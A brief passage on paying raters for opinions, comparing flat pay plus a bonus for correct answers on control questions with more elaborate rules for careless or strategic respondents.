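Flat pay for opinions avoids rewarding either conformity or collusion. It doesn't reward careful reading, but developers can add a bonus for correct answers to control questions. This combination may be a better choice than the more elaborate rules for dealing with careless raters and honest dissenters. It would do little to stop a strategic misreporter, who would collect the bonus too.
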